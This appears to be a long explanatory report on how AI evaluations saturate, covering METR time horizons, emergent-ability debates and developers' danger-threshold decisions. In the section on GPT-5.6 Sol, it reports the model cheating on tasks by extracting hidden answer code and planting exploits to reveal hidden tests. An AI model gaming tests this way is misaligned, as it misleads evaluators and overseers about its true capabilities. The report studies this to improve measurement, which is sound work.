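AI agents can also move through a test's range quickly in cybersecurity. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes the co-founder of Armadin, a company that uses AI to attack its clients' systems, as saying that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells such agents, so it has an interest in the claim. It also added its own training and human expertise, and when a developer works towards a test in this way, its agents can improve faster on that test than general progress in AI would suggest.

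### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in test scores well before these cases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). If abilities really appeared like this, a developer could not foresee them by testing smaller models.

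Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring created many of the jumps. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement became smooth. When they added more test problems, they also found that the smaller models scored above zero. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement, though they thought this could not explain every case.

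Suppose a task has ten steps, all of them must be right, and errors at different steps are independent. A system with 80% accuracy per step completes the task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and one with 98% accuracy completes it 82% of the time. An 18-point improvement in per-step accuracy therefore raises the score by 71 points.

With all-or-nothing scoring, a test provides warning later and its score rises somewhat faster. If single steps follow the usual curve with *a* = 1, a test of single steps takes 4.39 units of ability to go from 10% to 90%. The ten-step test takes 3.20 units, because accuracy per step only has to rise from 79% to 99%. If ability grows by four units a year, the ten-step test takes a little under 10 months and the single-step test takes 13. The ten-step score also reaches 10% nearly 11 months after the single-step score does, so most of a year's progress barely shows in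 it.

A smoother metric recovers that year. Accuracy per step can rise while the overall score is still close to zero, so an evaluator who records it can estimate when the model will be able to complete the whole task. The margin of safety in a rule-out evaluation depends on this kind of early signal.

The harm can rise sharply even when the smoother metric rises gradually. If a weapon works only when all ten steps are right, someone who gets nine right has no weapon, and the risk does rise from 11% to 82% as accuracy per step improves. Here the all-or-nothing score describes the danger correctly, and the smoother one is useful only for forecasting it.

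Forecasts made this way can also be wrong because the steps of a real task are seldom equally hard. If a system has 99% accuracy on nine steps and 20% on the tenth, its average is 91%, which would suggest a 39% chance of completing the task. The actual chance is 18%. If the next system is 99% accurate on all ten steps, the chance rises to 90%, though the average rises by only eight points. Errors may also not be independent, and a system that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

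### Predicting the next jump

Later evidence is mixed on whether better metrics make jumps predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict a model's performance on particular tasks from how well smaller models predict text. The expected straight-line relationship fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

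Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a cause of jumps that changing the metric may not remove. They trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points, and on some tasks the results fell into two groups, models that had learned the skill and models that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden leap. Developers could see such a leap too, because they can rarely afford to train their largest models more than once.

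The pace of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. Two separate straight lines best described three of the measures, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. In the time-in-range formula, that faster pace cuts the time needed to cross a test's range to between a half and a third of what the old trend implied, and the jump covers part of the range at once.

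Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate precisely, because several other accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well. The three measures are also weighted towards mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, an index built from machine-learning tasks with tight limits on attempts and tools, showed no acceleration. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that a capability will cross a test's range as quickly in one field as in another.

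ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game in ARC-AGI-3 worked, it generally played as efficiently as a person. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The test's designers had chosen a graded measure, the number of actions, and expected systems to keep needing far more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Because models became able to understand the games and play them efficiently at almost the same time, the graded score gave less warning than the designers had hoped.

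The records of play offered a different kind of signal. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning to find where each attempt went wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% a month later, ARC Prize noted that it treated the games as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had seen them as pictures, and that it succeeded on early levels. Less than two months later, the record score was 30%. One case can't establish that such notes give reliable warning, but these described a change in how the model played that was barely visible in its 1.5% score.

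## METR's time-horizon suite at the end of its range

METR's time horizon measures task length in human time, so it has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score capped at 100%. But the suite used to estimate it has a longest task, and between January and June 2026 the best models came so close to that limit that METR's estimates lost most of their precision. METR published its data and its doubts as this happened, so there is an unusually detailed record of how the measurement failed.

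### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the tasks in the current suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

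The people attempt each task without prior context, and METR thinks that professionals who knew the project would be faster. So a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Each model then attempts every task, typically six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It has the same shape as the curve in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. As METR (2026) sets it out, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

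*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

The chance of success is one half when the task length *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make each model's passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For example, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

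Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on METR's suite. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, meaning it would fail about one in five tasks that take a person that long. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.6, which means each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

The figure also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Writing for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors listed the 12-hour interpretation among the common misreadings and added that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

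### Why the estimate needs tasks that the model fails

A fitted curve can reliably estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the suite includes tasks much shorter and much longer than that. If a model passed every task, no single estimate would fit best. A few failures on the longest tasks are enough to produce an estimate, but it depends heavily on those few tasks.

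For Opus 4.6, METR's suite already had no tasks long enough for the fitted curve to predict almost certain failure. The curve gives the model a 50% chance of success on 12-hour tasks and still 37% on 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. It doesn't fall to 10% until nearly 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work, so the lower part of the curve was extrapolated from the rest.

Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reports. If a model completes three of the five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, because the sample is so small.

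Running the five tasks more often would barely narrow that range, because a model tends to either pass a task consistently or fail it consistently. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's horizon, it always passed about a third of them and always failed another third. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

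METR deliberately made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, according to a comment by one of the original paper's authors on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The commenter also conceded that time horizons use data inefficiently.

### A longer suite

METR released version 1.1 of the suite in January 2026, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, then the strongest model in the table, from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times.

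But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old version, and had to estimate the other 26. When METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, it concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 16 hours might take four hours or 64, and errors of this size can't average out with so few long tasks.

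The new version also gave different time horizons for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the original GPT-4's fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Because recent models' horizons rose and older models' fell, progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this explained relatively little of the difference. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

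Part of the difference between the 109-day and 89-day doubling times comes from the choice of tasks. METR could see this because both versions of the suite gave usable readings for several of the same models. That became harder with the next model, Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart on 20 February, three weeks after the new version came out.

### One model, several horizons

Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 11 months of progress at the pace METR had measured since 2024. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The central estimate of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Many readers took the jump as a sign of acceleration,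 but Lee points out that it could equally have been a statistical artefact.

That interval covers random variation in which tasks are in the suite and how each attempt turns out. It assumes that METR fits the curve correctly, and on 3 March METR corrected a mistake in the fitting. The old procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near the far end of the data, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The old penalty had tended to lower the horizons of weak models.

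METR then tested how other reasonable choices would change the results. Opus 4.6's results changed the most because it was closest to the end of the suite's range. The values for a shared slope, and the 80% values for the standard analysis and for private tasks alone, are calculated from the percentage changes METR gives.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
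| Same slope β for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
| Pretending it passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |

The last row is a thought experiment that gives the model a better record than it really had, yet the model's 50% horizon falls by a quarter. Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such a failure, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Failures on very easy tasks therefore account for some of the 12-hour horizon.

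Of the alternatives METR tried, using the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families that METR had held out of the fitting. Fitting a separate slope for each model, as the standard analysis does, apparently adds more noise than information.

The private-only result is lower largely because it leaves out a handful of tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of these five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the gains to the model being good at problems where it can keep improving a result. If so, the higher figure reflects real ability, but nearly five hours of it come from a handful of tasks of one type.

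The noise adjustment deals with errors in the human times. Overestimates can push tasks to the top of the list, so the tasks with the longest recorded times likely include several whose times are too high. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It warns that the result is very uncertain. A cruder check, treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

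All of the 50% values in the table lie within the interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of analysis. But the alternative analyses all give values below the published central estimate of 12 hours, so that estimate was probably somewhat high.

### A lower bound, and the case for the 80% horizon

The next model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon METR put at "at least 16 hours". On 8 May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The Mythos figure is a lower bound, so it can't be used as a point on a trend. It is consistent with both a one-third improvement and a tenfold one over Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

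METR also reports an 80% horizon, which was much shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview (he argues that the equivalent figure for real work inside AI laboratories is a matter of minutes). The suite has plenty of tasks longer than four hours, so the 80% horizon lies within the data, and one could argue on that basis that the suite had not run out.

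The objection has force for tracking progress, because the 80% horizon could still register changes that the 50% horizon no longer measured. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that when Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, no better than that of older models. The later rise to about four hours is nearly ninefold. The 27-minute figure comes from the older suite, but a change of tasks is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

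The 80% horizon is weaker if the aim is a precise value, because METR reads it off the same fitted curve and it depends more on the slope. With *h* fixed at 12 hours, raising β from 0.6 to 0.8 moves the 80% horizon from 1 hour 11 minutes to 2 hours 7 minutes. METR found that the choice of curve changed the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about two, compared with 1.5 for the 50% horizon. Those odd failures on very easy tasks also roughly halve the 80% horizon.

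The original suite also had few tasks near the new crossing point. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 between one and four hours long. The task descriptions were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, so a developer could have raised a model's horizon by training it on similar problems. Version 1.1 has more tasks, but a small group of similar tasks can still move the result.

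If the 80% horizon doubles every 89 days, the headroom would have lasted only about six months in any case, because going from four hours to 16 takes two doublings. The 80% horizon is also a poor guide to some dangers. An attacker who can try a long task ten times and needs only one success can use a model that succeeds only occasionally, and the suite can no longer measure what models can do at such low reliability.

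### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, cheating was a problem in addition to the shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

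METR has to record something for such an attempt, and the horizon depends almost entirely on what it records.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting these attempts as failures makes sense for measuring how often the model does the task as intended. But it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without cheating, or overestimate it, because METR can apply the rule only to the cheating it detects. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore not a safe lower bound, and taken literally it would make Sol slightly weaker than Opus 4.6.

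If METR counts the attempts as successes, it credits the model with work it didn't do. Finding a hidden answer takes a different skill from the one the task was supposed to measure, and how hard the answer is to find has little to do with how long the task takes a person.

Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining ones are a fair sample, and they were not. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the horizon. The upper end of the interval then rises to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, although the suite's longest task is about 30 hours.

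The decision about how to count cheating attempts would usually matter less for a model in the middle of the suite's range, because many honest failures on longer tasks would still largely determine the curve. Sol had few such failures, so the point where its curve crossed 50% depended on how the cheating attempts were counted. METR notes that cheating rates can also vary with the prompt and the exact wording of the instructions. Running the same tasks with different instructions might therefore have produced a different number of disputed attempts.

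METR treated none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion may well have been right, but the scores came from the model's developer, and relying on the trend assumes that the new model follows it. An independent test is most needed when that assumption could be wrong.

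### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The standard analysis also treats these steps as equal by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's data for 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks.

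They replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a curve whose slope could vary, requiring only that longer tasks not become easier on average. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is on average barely harder for an AI system than one that takes 2 minutes.

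A small gain in ability is enough to move a system's 50% point across most of the flat stretch. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Likewise, a system with a 15-minute horizon may be only very slightly more capable than one with a 4-minute horizon.

A flexible curve always fits the data used to create it at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian also compared predictions for task families left out of the fitting. Both versions of their method did better than the best of METR's own approaches on all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three task weightings. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For several of those systems, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the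 strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same.

The re-analysis corrects the older part of the chart but not the problem at the top, because no choice of curve can make up for missing long tasks.

Besides a time horizon, the fitting gives each system an ability score that doesn't need to be converted into minutes or hours. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's points therefore seem to track ability well even where their values in minutes are wrong. Readers can still use the chart's general shape to judge how fast models have improved, provided they don't take each value as a literal task length.

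The nearly straight relationship may not continue past 30 hours. Tasks that take people weeks might be only slightly harder for a model than tasks that take days, or much harder, and a suite with longer tasks would have to measure the relationship again. METR wanted harder tests for strong models, but longer tasks alone will not show whether another doubling of the horizon means as much progress as the last one.

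### Signs that a measurement is breaking down

The confidence intervals were the earliest sign that the suite was nearing the end of its range. The table shows the factor by which each limit differs from the estimate. The first five rows use METR's values from January 2026, before the March correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
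| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | 5.5 | 161 |

Up to o3, the intervals extend about equally far in both directions. From GPT-5 onwards the upper side is longer, and for Opus 4.6 it is more than twice as long as the lower side. This asymmetry suggests a shortage of tasks at the top of the range, because the models succeed often enough to put a lower bound on their ability but fail too rarely to put a firm upper bound on it. Width alone wouldn't show where the shortage is, since too few tasks at any level would widen the interval.

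Before version 1.1 came out, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was already more than 20 hours, 4.4 times the estimate. METR said at the time that this was probably noise from limited data. That was correct, but the shortage of data was also a sign that the suite was nearing the end of its range. The longer suite brought the ratio down to 2.3, but it rose to 5.5 with the next leading model.

METR later began reporting lower bounds instead of estimates. A result of "at least 16 hours" is still useful evidence that a model can do long tasks, but it doesn't help show that the model can't do longer ones. With only lower bounds, the suite can no longer measure how fast frontier models are improving.

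The last sign is a result that depends on which of several defensible analysis or scoring rules is used. An evaluator can check for it by repeating the analysis under those rules and comparing the spread with the published interval. For Opus 4.6, METR's alternatives stayed inside the interval. For Sol, METR's standard rule gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours and accepting them gave over 270, more than 20 times the standard estimate. Readers could not have learned this from the interval, because METR calculates it by resampling task families, tasks and attempts while keeping the scoring rule fixed.

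## Danger thresholds that tests can no longer rule out

A result such as METR's "at least 16 hours" shows what a model can do, but a developer that wants to release a model without stronger safeguards has to show that the model can't do something dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their tests could no longer show this in some fields, and had to decide how to treat a model that had passed those tests.

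### What a pass and a fail are worth

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, divides the company's danger tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. Failing a rule-out evaluation is evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. Passing one means only that the evaluation can no longer rule out the danger, and Anthropic notes that a pass doesn't imply that the model is dangerous. Rule-in evaluations set a higher bar and test for positive signs that a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and another senior official make the final decision.

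Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a test result should change an evaluator's estimate of danger. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is above a danger threshold, and gives it a test that 98% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 196 of the 200 dangerous ones would pass, as would 80 of the 800 safe ones. A pass therefore raises the probability of danger from 20% to 71% (196 of 276 passes), and a fail lowers it to about 0.6% (4 of 724 fails).

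Now suppose models improve generally until 90% of the safe ones also pass. Dangerous models then account for 196 of 916 passes, so a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only to 21%, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from it.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
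| Rule-out test when new | 98% | 10% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Same test after models improve | 98% | 90% | 4.8% | 21% |
| Rule-in test | 60% | 1% | 9.2% | 94% |

A rule-out test uses tasks that a dangerous model would be very unlikely to fail, so a fail is reassuring. But safe models can learn to do those tasks too. A fail on the old test would still be reassuring, but only 84 of the 1,000 models would now fail it.

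Passing ten old tests is often little more evidence of danger than passing one, because a model good enough to pass one is usually good enough to pass the others. If the results were independent, ten passes would raise the probability of danger to 37%, but tests of related skills are rarely independent.

Readers need some idea of how often safe models pass a test before they can interpret a pass, and developers have seldom provided that information. Stein-Perlman (2025) found in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why strong results were compatible with safety. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four published biology tests. OpenAI judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how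 it reached that judgment or what result would have changed it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said one of its biology tests was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold without mentioning the earlier statement.

### Sixteen researchers at Anthropic

One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic built research tasks and set a score on each that it considered worrying. Opus 4.6 passed most of those scores.

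| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code for AI hardware | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with an experimental harness) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Build software that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Scaled-down versions of real research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex cases) | 90% | 66% |
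| Repair 45 hard software faults | 22.5 repairs | 21.2 repairs |

Oddly, the model narrowly missed the lower checkpoint, which the software repairs belong to, while passing most of the harder tests. Anthropic took the repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the broken tasks that OpenAI found in that suite may explain the low score. A developer that had used only this test would have been reassured by very weak evidence about what the model could do.

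Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research, so they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the threshold. It based its decision primarily on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

Eleven staff members initially thought such a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely with three months of improvements, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the five in the last two groups and reported that they had either been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

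Anthropic used the same survey in a later risk report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR learned that one of the sixteen participants never directly gave the reassuring answer. The other fifteen did, but the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result as if they had all put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting participants write in a percentage.

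The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its main inputs for the decision, and asked which necessary abilities they did "not expect to see" in the next three months. It then followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so anyone who had underrated the model got no such chance to reconsider. METR saw only summaries of those conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it considered the follow-ups a minor problem. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. Participants' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

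METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even a reliable "no" to the replacement question from a better survey would therefore not have ruled out such a speedup.

METR based its conclusion largely on evidence outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of such automation. Those months of use are good evidence, but they come too late to inform the decision to release a model. METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6 was available sooner but very imprecise. The review was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

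Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar complaint about the card for the previous model, Opus 4.5. He agreed with Anthropic's judgments about the thresholds but thought the published evidence for them was thin. Even if he and METR are right about the model, the procedure could still be unreliable, because a procedure that needs outside knowledge to reach the right answer will fail when that knowledge is missing.

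Anthropic itself called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy requires a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and a higher standard of security. Anthropic prepared the report for Opus 4.6 and already had the security standard in place, so it could meet both requirements without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

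In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that the process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic's next cards relied partly on a different argument, which compared the new model with an existing one. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

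A comparison like this is easier to support than an absolute claim, because an evaluator needs only tests that can still separate the two models. But it carries over any mistake in the judgment about the earlier model, and a model that is no better overall may still be better at one dangerous task. The comparison also doesn't help with a model that advances the frontier, where the decision matters most.

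### Biology tests and laboratory trials

The biology threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic found that its automated tests for this were also largely saturated. Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the rule-out level on all six short computational tasks. It also scored 60% on questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, while biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on a subset of those questions.

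Some of Anthropic's tests for the next lower threshold have two cut-offs. On its long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out the lower level of danger, a score above 80% is evidence for it, and a score in between requires more investigation. Readers therefore know in advance what each result would mean, but the tests can still saturate. Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 90% on the two tasks.

With the automated tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work. In one trial, 20 biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with access to the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the result would be worrying if the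 groups differed significantly and some plans were fully successful, so this outcome did not meet that standard.

In another trial, experts were asked to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and the protocols were scored by their number of critical failures, out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the difficulties people face when trying to carry out a protocol.

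| Model that participants used | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

All three results are above both limits, so the change did not affect the decision about Opus 4.6. But under the old limit, Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the warning level. Moving a limit after results have come close to it makes the next reassuring result harder to trust, even if the reason for the change is sound.

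The results also improve with more time, but not with each newer model. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on most of the biology tests, yet people who used it did slightly worse in this trial. Anthropic acknowledges that the extra day may explain some of the difference. A moderate increase in danger would be hard to detect with a trial that can't separate the effect of a new model from that of an extra day.

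A larger experiment had a similar problem. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few people finishing in either group, the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect even if the models were useful.

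The researchers also pooled results from the separate laboratory tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. If a policy treated a doubling as dangerous, this trial could neither establish a doubling nor rule one out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, the researchers would have needed roughly 640 participants, about four times as many as the trial had.

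The trial still has one important advantage over a question set, because participants had to do physical work in a laboratory. It showed that models from mid-2025 did not make it easy for novices to complete the whole sequence. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models, and a trial large enough to measure a moderate effect would take even longer to organise.

### OpenAI's two decisions on cyberattacks

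Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so high scores on its cyber tests did not trigger a decision. Anthropic called all of the tests saturated, though Opus 4.6 scored only 66% on one. The company said it could no longer use the current benchmarks to track progress and strengthened its monitoring for misuse.

Under the thresholds in OpenAI's policy, a model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI predicted in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that models would soon reach this level, and in February 2026 it applied the label to GPT-5.3-Codex.

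OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that serve as early warnings. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to do so. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule this out, so it would treat the model as High as a precaution.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved unevenly on its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Both models did equally well on professional hacking puzzles. On a test of flaws in web applications, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, a gap of about one challenge out of 34. The improvement was clearer on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from 8. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, so a gap of about one challenge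 may have contributed to the change of label.

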